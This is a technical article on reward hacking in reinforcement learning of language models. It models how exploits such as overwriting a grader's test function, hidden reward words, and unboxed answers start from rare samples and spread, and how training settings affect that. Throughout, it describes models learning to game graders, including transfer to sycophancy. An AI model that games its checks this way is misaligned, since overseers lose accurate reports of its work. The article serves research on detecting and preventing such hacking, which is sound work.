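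The effect also appears in real models. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. That share was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. In the same runs, the accuracy of a single attempt rose steadily with group size, from 36.2% to 39.2%. The model trained with groups of 8 was therefore more reliable than the one trained with groups of 2, but it had lost more of its rare solutions.

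The proposed remedy gives less weight to groups that mostly succeed, which raised the figure for groups of 8 to 70.3%. It was designed for honest solutions and has not been tried on an exploit. But the trainer cannot distinguish a rare honest solution from a rare exploit that earns the same reward, so methods that protect one probably protect the other.

Shrinkage thus gives some protection to a run in which the model quickly gets better at the real task. This protection is weaker on prompts the model never solves, because a group in which every sample fails produces no update that could make the exploit less likely. An exploit that works on every prompt can persist on those prompts and reappear later.

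### Settings that change how widely the model explores

Several settings affect how many different answers the model tries. Most experiments on these settings concern honest learning or other kinds of reward, so the evidence about rare exploits is incomplete.

**Temperature.** The sampling temperature controls how often the model chooses an unlikely next token. Suppose an exploit begins with a token that the model chooses one time in a thousand at temperature 1. The model would choose it about three times in a thousand at 1.2, and about once in 5,600 at 0.8. A real exploit involves many tokens, and a higher temperature also produces more broken code, so the net effect on p0 has to be measured.

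No published experiment seems to have varied temperature and tracked a rare coding exploit. Two studies of other rewards suggest that temperature changes the timing more than the result. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studied training that rewards agreement with the majority answer, and found that a higher temperature changes how fast the model collapses onto one answer but not whether it does. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes training on a reward computed from the model's own uncertainty about each token. The model learned to game this reward and ended up writing very short answers at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

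An **entropy bonus** rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, but its coefficient is hard to set. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a coefficient that let variety fall on mathematics data but made it grow excessively on a mixture of mathematics and code. Hwang and Hwang found that a related bonus for rare answers works only when its coefficient is above a threshold. For groups of 16, the threshold is about 0.37 if the trainer adds the bonus before dividing by the group's standard deviation, and two to three times that if the trainer adds it afterwards.

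In the mathematics runs of Plyusov and colleagues, an entropy bonus raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 69.5%. The bonus therefore kept more of the rare rewarded answers, and it could keep a rare exploit in the policy in the same way, although nobody appears to have tested this.

GRPO's clipping range limits how much one batch can raise the probability of a token. Once the updated model makes the token more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was at sampling, raising it further does not improve the objective. A common version sets the upper limit separately, as epsilon high. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before the limit takes effect, and at 0.28 it can rise to 1.28%. A higher limit therefore lets rare choices grow faster. The limit makes no difference in a trainer that takes a single gradient step on fresh rollouts, as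 in the puzzle study, because the model being updated is still identical to the one that sampled them. *Magistral* adjusts this limit instead of using an entropy bonus because the limit behaved more predictably across datasets.

The puzzle study is the best evidence on group size, prompts per step and repeated prompts. Larger groups on a fixed budget reduced the chance of take-off, and repeated problems increased it. Spreading 1,600 problems over four times as many steps, with fewer problems in each, left the chance of take-off at 6 of 10, so the total number of groups mattered rather than the number per step. The overwrite runs drew 3,200 groups from 992 problems, so the model saw each problem about three times. Prompt order affected the time of onset in the runs by Deng and colleagues, but no study has isolated the effect of repeating prompts on an exploit.

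If a team increases the group size G and keeps the number of prompts and steps the same, the total number of rollouts also increases. For an exploit that is rare everywhere, doubling G then nearly doubles the count. Larger groups can therefore help or hinder an exploit, depending on whether the team adds rollouts or cuts prompts or steps to keep the total fixed.

*sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) recommends a group size of about 1/p for each prompt, where p is the share of attempts that earn reward. The method estimates p from eight samples per prompt before training, drops the prompts that the model nearly always solves, and keeps only a tenth of those it never solves. For the overwrite exploit, 1/p0 would be about 1,100 rollouts, which is impractical. The runs show that groups this large are also unnecessary for an exploit that transfers between prompts. The filter could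 also keep a prompt because one of its eight samples happened to exploit the grader, which would make the prompt look hard but learnable.

Hints in the prompt have the strongest experimental support, and they can raise the starting rate by a large factor. Golechha and colleagues described three coding hacks in the system prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. Detailed descriptions in English led to hacking more consistently than subtle hints or actual code. In a separate comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to hack under all six prompts tested, and did so earliest when the prompt asked for it.

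Telling a model to avoid a topic can make it find a related exploit sooner. Prime Intellect gave a model with one billion parameters a hidden reward for using the word "silver". Use of the word began rising rapidly at step 64 with no system message, and at step 41 when the message told the model not to write about metals. For a model with three billion parameters, the steps were 66 and 53. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, even in a prohibition.

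However, more information does not always lead to more hacking. *Steering RL Training* describes a version of the overwrite prompt that explained more fully how the test function should behave. The model still learned to hack within 200 steps, but its final hacking rate was about 21%, compared with 79% in the standard environment. The researchers ran this version only once.

### Runs in which no hacking emerged

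Failures to learn an exploit are less well documented than successes, but they are the best check on the idea that exploits always spread. In one of the clearest examples, Golechha and colleagues trained their document-tuned models with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with no hint in the prompt. None of the models hacked without wider exploration than the prompted runs had needed. The researchers raised both epsilon high and the group size, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

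With those settings, the Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learned to hack in both of their runs, while the GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters did not learn to in any run. All four started from an extremely low hacking rate. When the researchers accidentally combined the fine-tuning with the prompt that described the hacks, the GPT-OSS models learned to hack too. This is consistent with the GPT-OSS models having had too few early successes before, but the two families also differ in their earlier training, since OpenAI had already put the GPT-OSS models through its full training process.

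EleutherAI also saw little hacking, with different models. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in its environment with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers tried single answers, second attempts with feedback, and different exploit mixtures and training settings, but hacking grew very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told the model to look for exploits. In one example, the gap between the vulnerable and secure graders' scores rose a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks behind that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed.

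EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B used 13 other kinds in under 5% of cases when the prompt did not ask for hacks, compared with about 25% for GPT-OSS 20B. But Qwen3-4B readily learned the overwrite, and GPT-OSS failed to learn to hack in the Institute's runs, so model family alone does not predict whether a run will learn an exploit.

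The variety of exploits may explain more. In the overwrite environment, a success on one problem teaches the policy a few lines of code that work on all the others. When there are 26 kinds of exploit, a success with one may do little to teach the rest. If 46 successful groups were divided evenly among 26 kinds that shared nothing, each kind would get fewer than two. A team should count successes separately for each exploit that needs its own trick, and add the counts only where success with one plausibly teaches another.

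*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers rigged a language-model grader to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. A policy they had seeded with unboxed answers began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after the grader had accepted about 300 of them. An unseeded policy produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw.

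These cases seem to conflict with Prime Intellect's claim that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks, and that rare ones are merely slow. The claim rests on words that appeared in as few as 0.16% of answers before training, in runs of 12,800 answers, and it requires only that the starting rate be above zero. The conflict mostly disappears when each exploit is compared with the number of chances it had:

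| Run | Rollouts | Successful exploits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite-tests, to step 90 | 23,040 | at most about 21 expected | regular hacking in all observed runs |
| "Tuesday" in forest stories | 12,800 | about 20 expected | in 47.7% of stories by step 100 |
| Unboxed answers, seeded policy, to step 150 | 38,400 | about 300 observed | exploitation began |
| Unboxed answers, unseeded policy | 76,800 | at most 5 observed | none |

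The expected numbers are based on starting rates, while the observed ones include any growth during training, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figure for "Tuesday" is especially uncertain because it appears to be based on one story in 640. Still, the rarest exploit that spread had a rate of about one in a thousand, and its run was long enough to reward it about twenty times. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* argues that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is many orders of magnitude below one over the number of completions.

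Prime Intellect is therefore right that no particular percentage is safe. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts should succeed about 0.5 times on average in a run of 51,200 rollouts and 20 times in a run of two million. But calling a rare exploit "merely slow" goes too far, because it can become rarer while the model improves at the real task, and a run of ordinary length may end before its frequency recovers.

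For planning, a team should calculate the expected number of successes from the highest starting rate that the measurements allow, which is about 3/n after a clean sample of n rollouts. Keeping the expected number below 10 then takes a clean sample about 0.3 times the size of the run, or about 15,000 rollouts for a run of 51,200. In the puzzle world, a count of 10 still meant a one-in-ten chance of take-off, and the overwrite exploit may need fewer successes than the switch did. A team that wants more assurance has to aim for a count below one or keep checking the rollouts during training.

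## Estimating how fast the exploit spreads

The expected number of successful groups helps a team judge whether an exploit will catch on. To estimate how many steps it would have before takeover, the team also needs to know how the push toward the exploit changes as the exploit becomes more common. A model with one prompt and one trainable parameter can be solved exactly. It gives two growth laws, depending on the optimizer, and they differ greatly for rare exploits.

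### One prompt and one logit

Suppose the policy answers a single prompt in one of two ways. With probability p it uses the exploit and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it makes an honest attempt, fails, and earns 0. One number θ, the *logit*, sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The logit is the log of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so it is 0 when p is 50%, −4.6 at 1%, and −7.0 at 0.09%.

The average reward is p, so an exploit has an advantage of 1 − p and a failed attempt has one of −p. Each sampled rollout moves the logit by its advantage times its *score*, which is the rate at which the logarithm of that rollout's probability changes as θ rises. Weighting the two kinds of rollout by how often they occur gives the average push:

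| Rollout | How often | Advantage | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | p | 1 − p | 1 − p | p(1 − p)² |
| Failed attempt | 1 − p | −p | −p | p²(1 − p) |

The contributions add up to p(1 − p), so with small steps the logit climbs at dθ/dt = p(1 − p), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The probability changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in the logit, so that factor enters a second time:

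dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same law for a small problem of this type and attributed the slow start to on-policy sampling. If a teacher supplied the rewarded answer at every step, the gradient on its logit would be 1 − p, which is largest when the answer is rare. On-policy training multiplies that gradient by p on average, because the policy learns from the answer only when it samples it.

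Integrating the law from a starting rate p0 to 50% gives the time to takeover:

T = 1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)

For a rare exploit, the first term is far larger than the others, so T is close to 1/p0. An exploit that is half as common therefore takes about twice as long to spread.

### Growth without the extra factor

In the *replicator equation*, a simpler law from evolutionary biology, a type's share of a population grows at a rate proportional to that share times the type's advantage. For the exploit this gives dp/dt = p(1 − p). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the two laws and shows that the plain policy gradient has an extra factor of the action's own probability. That factor makes the policy slow to return to an action it has nearly abandoned, even when the action has become the best one.

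The *natural gradient* removes the factor. It divides the ordinary gradient by a measure of how sensitive the policy's distribution is to the parameter, and for a single logit that measure is p(1 − p). The logit then climbs at a constant speed of 1 whatever the value of p, which is the replicator equation again. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) makes the same comparison for a softmax over many options: plain gradient ascent only resembles the replicator equation, and natural gradient ascent recovers it. The time to takeover is now ln((1 − p0)/p0), which depends only on the logarithm of the starting rate:

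| Starting rate | Time to 50%, plain gradient | Time to 50%, replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1,124 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 13.3 | 2.2 |

The two columns use different units, so only ratios within a column are meaningful. Lowering the starting rate from 1% to 0.09% makes the wait about ten times longer under the plain gradient and one and a half times longer under the replicator law.

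The extra factor also affects which of several exploits takes over. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) proved in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that, under the plain gradient, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their probability-weighted advantages. The more common of two outcomes with equal rewards therefore pulls ahead. In their grid experiment, 35 paths led to one endpoint and 7 to another with the same reward, and after training with GRPO, nearly every attempt went to the first. Similarly, if two exploits both earn full reward, the initially more common one should tend to crowd out the other.

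### The shape of the curve

Under the plain gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.09% stays rare for most of the time before takeover. Its share has doubled to 0.18% halfway through that time, and is still just under 1% after nine-tenths of it. It rises from 10% to 50% in the last 1.2%. Growth is faster than exponential because each success makes the next one come sooner and also makes the update stronger.

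The replicator law gives exponential growth at first. The same exploit reaches 2.9% at the halfway point and 33% at nine-tenths of the way, so a team has much more warning relative to the total time. On a linear scale, both curves look flat for a long stretch, then rise fast and saturate.

The exploit rate rises fastest at 50%, where the push also peaked in the earlier example with groups of 16. When the reward is either 0 or 1, the push on the logit equals the reward's variance across rollouts, p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 at 50%, but only about 0.01 at 1% and 99%.

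Under the plain gradient, the exploit saturates as slowly as it starts, taking as long to go from 90% to 99% as from 1% to 10%. The share of other answers shrinks roughly as 1/t, the convergence rate that *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives for the plain softmax policy gradient. A run that seems to level off somewhat below 100% may therefore still be moving toward the exploit.

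### Testing the laws on planted words

The forest-story runs by Prime Intellect are a good test because they come close to the one-prompt model. Each of the six runs trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps of 128 stories at a learning rate of 0.0001, using a prompt that asked only for a story and rewarding a different word. The table compares the time each word took to appear in half the stories with the times the two laws predict. The predictions use the published starting rates, and each law's time scale is set so that its prediction for "Forgotten" is exact.

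| Word | Stories with the word before training | Steps to 50% | Plain gradient | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 431 | 29 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 26 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 24 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – |

The starting rates appear to come from 640 stories, which would make them 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 hits. No smaller sample gives all six figures after rounding, and 640 is five batches of 128. The 95% range is about 0.04% to 1.1% for Copper and about 0.1% to 1.4% for Ocean, and both overlap almost entirely with the range for Tuesday. The differences among these three words are therefore almost no evidence about the growth law, and a line fitted through them would mostly follow sampling noise.

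Midnight and Forgotten are better measured. Midnight started at a fifth of Forgotten's rate and took 1.6 times as long to spread. The replicator law predicts a ratio of 1.7, and the plain gradient predicts 4.3. Even with both starting rates at the ends of their 95% ranges that most favour the plain gradient, it predicts 1.9. Prime Intellect describes the relation above about 1% as log-linear, with each doubling of the starting rate saving three to five steps, as the replicator law predicts. That description rests on these two words, since Whisper started above 50%.

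The replicator law also fails below 1%. The rare words spread much more slowly than it predicts, though still much faster than the plain gradient predicts. For the replicator law to explain Copper's 45 steps, Copper's starting rate would have to be about 0.004%. At that rate, the chance of finding two or more hits in 640 stories is about one in 3,000.

Sporadic sampling is probably part of the reason. A word with a rate of 0.3% appears about once every two or three steps in batches of 128, so many early steps don't reinforce it. Prime Intellect calls this an early search phase. "Tuesday" may also have been harder to learn because it doesn't fit a story about an ancient forest. Rewarding it changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points each, including "iron" by 20 points and "seven" by 12. The model was learning to write a different kind of story, which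 is a larger change than moving one logit. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, since a copper key fits into a forest story.

Prime Intellect also tracked the variance of the hidden reward in a second set of runs. The prompts there came with checks such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences", and the score combined a visible reward for passing them with a hidden reward for the word "silver". The runs went through three phases:

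1. Silver was almost absent, and the variance of the hidden reward was near zero.
2. Silver rose from near zero to about half of the answers over roughly 20 steps, and the variance climbed steeply.
3. Silver passed 50% and stayed there, and the variance fell back toward zero.

In every run that learned the hack, the variance peaked within two steps of silver passing 50%, when silver appeared in 34% to 58% of answers. This is expected because the variance, p(1 − p), reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50% and is still 0.22 at 34% and 0.24 at 58%. The 20-step ramp is more informative about speed. In the replicator fit to the forest words, the logit rises by about 0.22 per step, which would take a word from 1% to 50% in about 20 steps.

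### What the optimizer changes

The one-logit derivation assumes that step size is proportional to gradient size, which isn't true of Adam or its close variants, the optimizers used in most language-model training. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient is small but steady, this division cancels its size, and the parameter moves by about the full learning rate at every step. The single logit therefore climbs at a constant rate under Adam, as in the replicator law, even though Adam is using the plain gradient.

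The cancellation is only partial when the signal is sporadic. If the logit receives a gradient g on only one step in a hundred, and nothing otherwise, the average gradient is g/100. The average squared gradient is g²/100, whose square root is g/10, so Adam's average step is a tenth of the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the average step would be a hundredth of its size with a success at every step. An exploit too rare to appear in most batches should therefore grow more slowly than the replicator law predicts but faster than the plain gradient predicts, as the rare words did. Prime Intellect does not name its optimizer, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

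In a real network, the parameters that produce the exploit also produce the model's other outputs. If gradients from ordinary answers dominate Adam's running average of squared gradients, Adam divides the exploit's small gradient by a large number, and much of the boost disappears.

*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) isolated Adam's effect in a one-dimensional problem where the training objective damps the gradient. Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, usually 10⁻⁸. With that value, Adam converged much faster than plain gradient descent when the damping was strong. With a value of 1, large enough to dominate the running average, it behaved like plain gradient descent. Consistent with this, runs with a simpler optimizer in the puzzle-world study needed more successful groups before the rare behaviour began to spread rapidly. GRPO's division by the group's standard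 deviation also enlarges weak signals, by an amount calculated in the section on advantages.

In both laws, takeover time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the runs by Deng and colleagues are consistent with this. At a learning rate of 0.00003, less than half their usual 0.00007, both of their methods for predicting takeover had an error of exactly zero. The most likely explanation is that none of the ten runs reached 50%, in which case the researchers record the last step as the takeover time. At the lower rate, takeover at around step 90 would move to about step 210, beyond the end of a 200-step run.

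### How success on one prompt raises the exploit on others

A real run has hundreds of prompts or more, and they share the model's parameters. Reinforcing one answer changes the probability of every other answer. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, write the effect to a first approximation as

change in ln(probability of answer i) ≈ learning rate × advantage of answer j × K

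Here K, the *coupling*, is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which measures how far the answers depend on the same parameters in the same direction. If K is positive, rewarding one answer makes the other more likely, and if K is negative, less likely. On mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found much higher coupling between correct solutions by the same method than between solutions by different methods, where it was weak or negative. An exploit that uses the same few lines of code on every problem should likewise have a strongly positive coupling with itself across prompts, though nobody seems to have measured it.

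Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what coupling does when there are many prompts. In this model each of N prompts has its own parameter, and all of them also share one, whose influence on each logit is λ. A prompt's own parameter learns only when that prompt comes up, so it receives 1/N of the training signal. The shared parameter receives all of it. Ding applied the model to training that rewards agreement with the majority answer, but its structure carries over to an exploit. With the push p(1 − p) from the one-logit model, the logit of prompt i climbs at

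p_i(1 − p_i)/N + λ² × (average of p(1 − p) over all prompts)

The prompt's own exploit rate enters the second term only as one of the N values in the average. On a prompt where the model almost never uses the exploit, it can therefore still move toward the exploit at a speed that the other prompts set.

How far the exploit spreads between prompts depends on the coupling strength λ². Suppose the exploit rate is 20% on ten of 1,000 prompts and 0.01% on the rest. If λ² = 0.01, increasing the rate on the ten prompts to 95% raises the rate on the other 990 by only about half, and the effect then fades because rewards on the ten no longer vary much. If λ² = 1, the same increase raises the rate on the 990 about fifty-fold, to 0.5%. At that rate, exploits on the 990 prompts can themselves increase the shared parameter.

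In Ding's setting, different problems initially favour different answers, so their pushes on the shared parameter cancel out until random noise favours one answer. An exploit should spread more readily than Ding's collapse onto a single answer, because every prompt where the exploit works pushes the same way. Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that compared two sums. A version without any shared direction never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, the model collapsed more often the stronger the bias was, and almost always once it was as strong as the problem-specific part. Predictions from the initial network were correct in 71% of cases. The errors were mostly missed collapses, partly because the couplings changed during training.

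Ding's simulations needed more problems to collapse with Adam than with plain gradient descent, probably because Adam enlarges the small gradients of the problem-specific parameters, which reduces the shared parameter's advantage. Adam may therefore speed up an exploit on prompts where it already occurs while weakening its relative effect on other prompts.

Sharing parameters can also slow learning. In Schaul and colleagues' two-task example, the tasks require opposite changes to the shared parameter, so progress on the first can worsen performance on the second. Learning on the second task then stalls until the first is nearly learned. Exploits that require conflicting changes could slow each other's learning in the same way, which may contribute to the slow growth of hacking in EleutherAI's environment with 26 kinds of exploit.

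Hacking can also spread beyond the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, before and after reinforcement learning on their arithmetic puzzle. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% for the original model to 38%. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after fine-tuning on another model's solutions and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

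*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found a similar effect between quite different kinds of hack. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, though the training never rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Because these experiments trained a model specifically to exploit rewards, they show that such transfer is possible but are weaker evidence of how often it happens in an ordinary run.

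### Turning the laws into a forecast

Once the exploit appears often enough to count, a team can apply the laws to its own run by plotting the log-odds of the exploit's share against the training step. The plot is a straight line under the replicator law and curves upward under the plain gradient.

Suppose the exploit's share of answers is 1% at step 40 and 3% at step 50. The log-odds have risen from −4.60 to −3.48, so the replicator law predicts takeover about 31 steps later, while the plain gradient predicts it about 6 steps later. The true figure is uncertain within that range, and a team that needs time to react should plan for the shorter estimate. The shares must be averages over several steps, since 1% of a 256-answer step is only two or three answers.

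The speed varies a good deal across runs. In the overwrite rerun by Li and colleagues, the exploit reached 24.2% at step 80. If it began at 0.09% and its log-odds rose linearly, they rose by about 0.07 per step, so the exploit doubled every nine or ten steps while it was rare. The forest words doubled about every three steps at the rate that fits Forgotten and Midnight.

Forecasting before the run starts is harder, because luck in the first few successes shifts the whole curve. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times on Qwen3-4B, then used the median takeover step of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average.

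Their simulator, SimHack, did better, with an average error of 11.3%. It represents each prompt by the chances of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and updates their log-odds after each simulated step. The update combines the transfer between prompts with a term that amplifies changes already under way. The researchers estimated both from ten runs of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B in the same environment, without running the larger model. Those ten runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the 4B model. Without the slow-learning-rate recipe, which had zero error, the average errors are about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the five real runs.

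The method works only if somebody already knows the exploit, can label it reliably, and has small runs in which it spreads. It suits teams that have to choose among training recipes for an environment with a known flaw they can't fix.

The simulator ranks prompts by how strongly a hack on each one raises hacking on the others. In the environment with visible example tests, the top prompt asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the model's answer returned the three example outputs and zero for every other input. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same training prompts. In real runs, takeover came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, and accuracy before takeover was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

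When prompts were ordered from easiest to hardest, as in many training recipes, the exploit took over earlier than it did under many of the alternative orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in the run, when correct answers are rare and give the exploit little competition.

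## Checking whether honest solutions can compete

In the overwrite environment, a correct solution earns the same 3.5 as a successful overwrite, so honest solutions raise the group average that the exploit has to beat. Take a group of 16 rollouts with one exploit, and vary how many of the other 15 are correct:

| Correct answers among the other 15 | Group average | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
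| 0 | 0.69 | +2.81 |
| 4 | 1.44 | +2.06 |
| 8 | 2.19 | +1.31 |
| 12 | 2.94 | +0.56 |
| 15 | 3.50 | 0 |

The exploit gains most on prompts that the model cannot solve, but it gains something on any prompt where at least one answer fails. Each correct answer gets the same advantage as the exploit, so in the third row the eight correct answers together get eight times the exploit's push. Whether honest solutions can compete depends on how often the model solves its prompts and how much a push on one prompt carries over to the others.

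### Equal rewards, unequal growth

Suppose a policy answers a single prompt correctly with probability p_G, exploits the grader with probability p_H, and otherwise fails. Correct answers and exploits earn 1, and failures earn 0. If p = p_G + p_H is the share of answers that the grader accepts, every accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − p. If each kind of answer has its own logit, Sinha and colleagues' result for equally rewarded outcomes applies, and under the plain policy gradient the logarithm of the ratio p_H/p_G changes at

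(1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Moya and colleagues use this case to show that the exploit gains on the correct answer only if it is already more common. With correct answers at 20% and exploits at 0.09%, the exploit's rate of gain is −0.16, so correct answers quickly pull further ahead. With correct answers at 0.01% and exploits still at 0.09%, the rate is +0.0008, so the exploit pulls further ahead, but about 200 times more slowly.

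*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proved the same result for GRPO and checked it on a toy policy with a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. Training concentrated on whichever correct output started out most likely. When the three started out equally likely, sampling noise put one ahead, and training then concentrated on that one.

This depends on the optimizer. Under the replicator law, the probabilities of all accepted answers grow by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays constant. Real runs with Adam probably fall between the two laws.

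Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for whole strategies, which they define as sets of rollouts that an update tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that if the learning rate is small and test accuracy stays above zero, GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, eventually put nearly all of the probability for a prompt on one strategy. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent this, because the penalty is too weak when the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best strategies is large enough.

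Their strategies are ways of solving mathematics problems, but a strategy's average reward matters for exploits too. Training can make the model attempt honest solutions more often, but on a hard problem most attempts fail. If the model solves 20% of problems, an honest attempt that compiles earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 on average, while a working overwrite earns 3.5 nearly every time. At 49% solved, the honest attempt earns about 2.0. A correct honest solution earns as much as a working overwrite, but the gap in average reward closes only as the solve rate approaches the reliability of the exploit. A rollout that both attempts the problem and overwrites the tests always earns 3.5, which may be why the overwrite also spread to problems that the model solved correctly.

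Training can also reduce honest skill on the prompts where the exploit has the least competition. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the untrained model's. Updates on problems with high success rates made correct answers to other problems less likely, and on-policy training rarely has a correct answer to reinforce on a problem that the model almost never solves. These runs had no exploit, but in a run with one, the same drift would leave the hard prompts more open to it.

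### The hacked share of accepted answers

The one-prompt formula cannot describe a run in which every prompt shares the same parameters. Moya and colleagues derive a general version. Acceptance, p, is the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and the hacked share, q, is the share of those accepted answers that are exploits. They follow the log-odds z = ln(q/(1 − q)), which rises when exploits gain on correct answers. Under exact gradient ascent on the grader's reward,

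dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the average scores of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers. Each is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that kind of answer fastest. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the policy stops changing once the grader accepts every answer or rejects every answer.

The second term in the brackets is the *hack bias*. Exploits supply a fraction q of the accepted answers, so they supply the same fraction of the push toward accepted answers. This term is never negative, and for given scores it grows with q, which is the same feedback loop as before.

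The first term, the *correctness-to-hack leakage*, measures whether the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. Suppose that rejected programs tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and exploits shortest. Training toward correct answers then favours shorter programs, which helps the exploit even more, so the leakage is positive. If rejected programs instead look like clumsy versions of the exploit, training away from them also moves the model away from the exploit, and the leakage is negative.

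The first test is a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the policy picks from a fixed list of answers to each prompt, and its numbers are simple enough to work by hand. Two features of each answer matter. The first separates accepted answers from rejected ones, and the second separates exploits from correct answers. On average, exploits have features (1, 1), correct answers (1, −1) and rejected answers (0, −0.5). The difference between exploits and correct answers is (0, 2), whose squared length is 4, and the difference between correct and rejected answers is (1, −0.5). The leakage is the dot product of these differences, 0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and the hack bias is 4q, where q is the hacked share. The two cancel at q = 0.25, so exploits should gain on correct answers above that share and lose ground below it.

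In these runs the grader accepted two-thirds of the answers at the start:

| Starting hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Share of correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | fell throughout |

The middle row shows that accuracy alone can mislead. Exploits were growing relative to correct answers from the first step, but accuracy still rose for a while because the model was also learning to avoid rejected answers. A team with a strict grader should therefore plot the hacked share of accepted answers alongside accuracy, as well as the exploit rate across all answers, which can grow while the hacked share falls.

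Moya and colleagues then kept the starting hacked share at 0.3 and changed only the rejected answers. When these resembled exploits even less than correct answers did, the leakage was +1, and correctness rose briefly and then fell. When they resembled exploits more, the leakage was −3, and correctness rose throughout the plotted range. Two runs with the same exploit, starting rate and solve rate can therefore end differently if the model's failures differ.

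For a rare exploit, the hack bias starts tiny. If the model solves 20% of problems and exploits 0.09%, q is about 0.45%, so leakage determines the direction at first. In the overwrite runs, most rejected answers were ordinary attempts that, like correct answers, did not contain `run_tests()`. Leakage on that feature would therefore be close to zero, and little would keep the exploit from spreading. This is only a guess, because nobody appears to have measured the two terms in a language model.

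The same researchers did run GRPO on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, and measured the outcome. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules and write out a 12-digit result, of which the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Then they trained it for 20 rounds of 16 answers:

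| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds, and a second fine-tuning mixture ended with 0.5% correct. The reward curve alone would have suggested that training was going very well. But this model had already seen many demonstrations of the exploit, and more than half of its accepted answers were hacks at the start. The run shows how quickly an exploit that is already more common than honest solutions can displace them, in 320 answers here, but it gives little evidence about how a rare exploit becomes more common.

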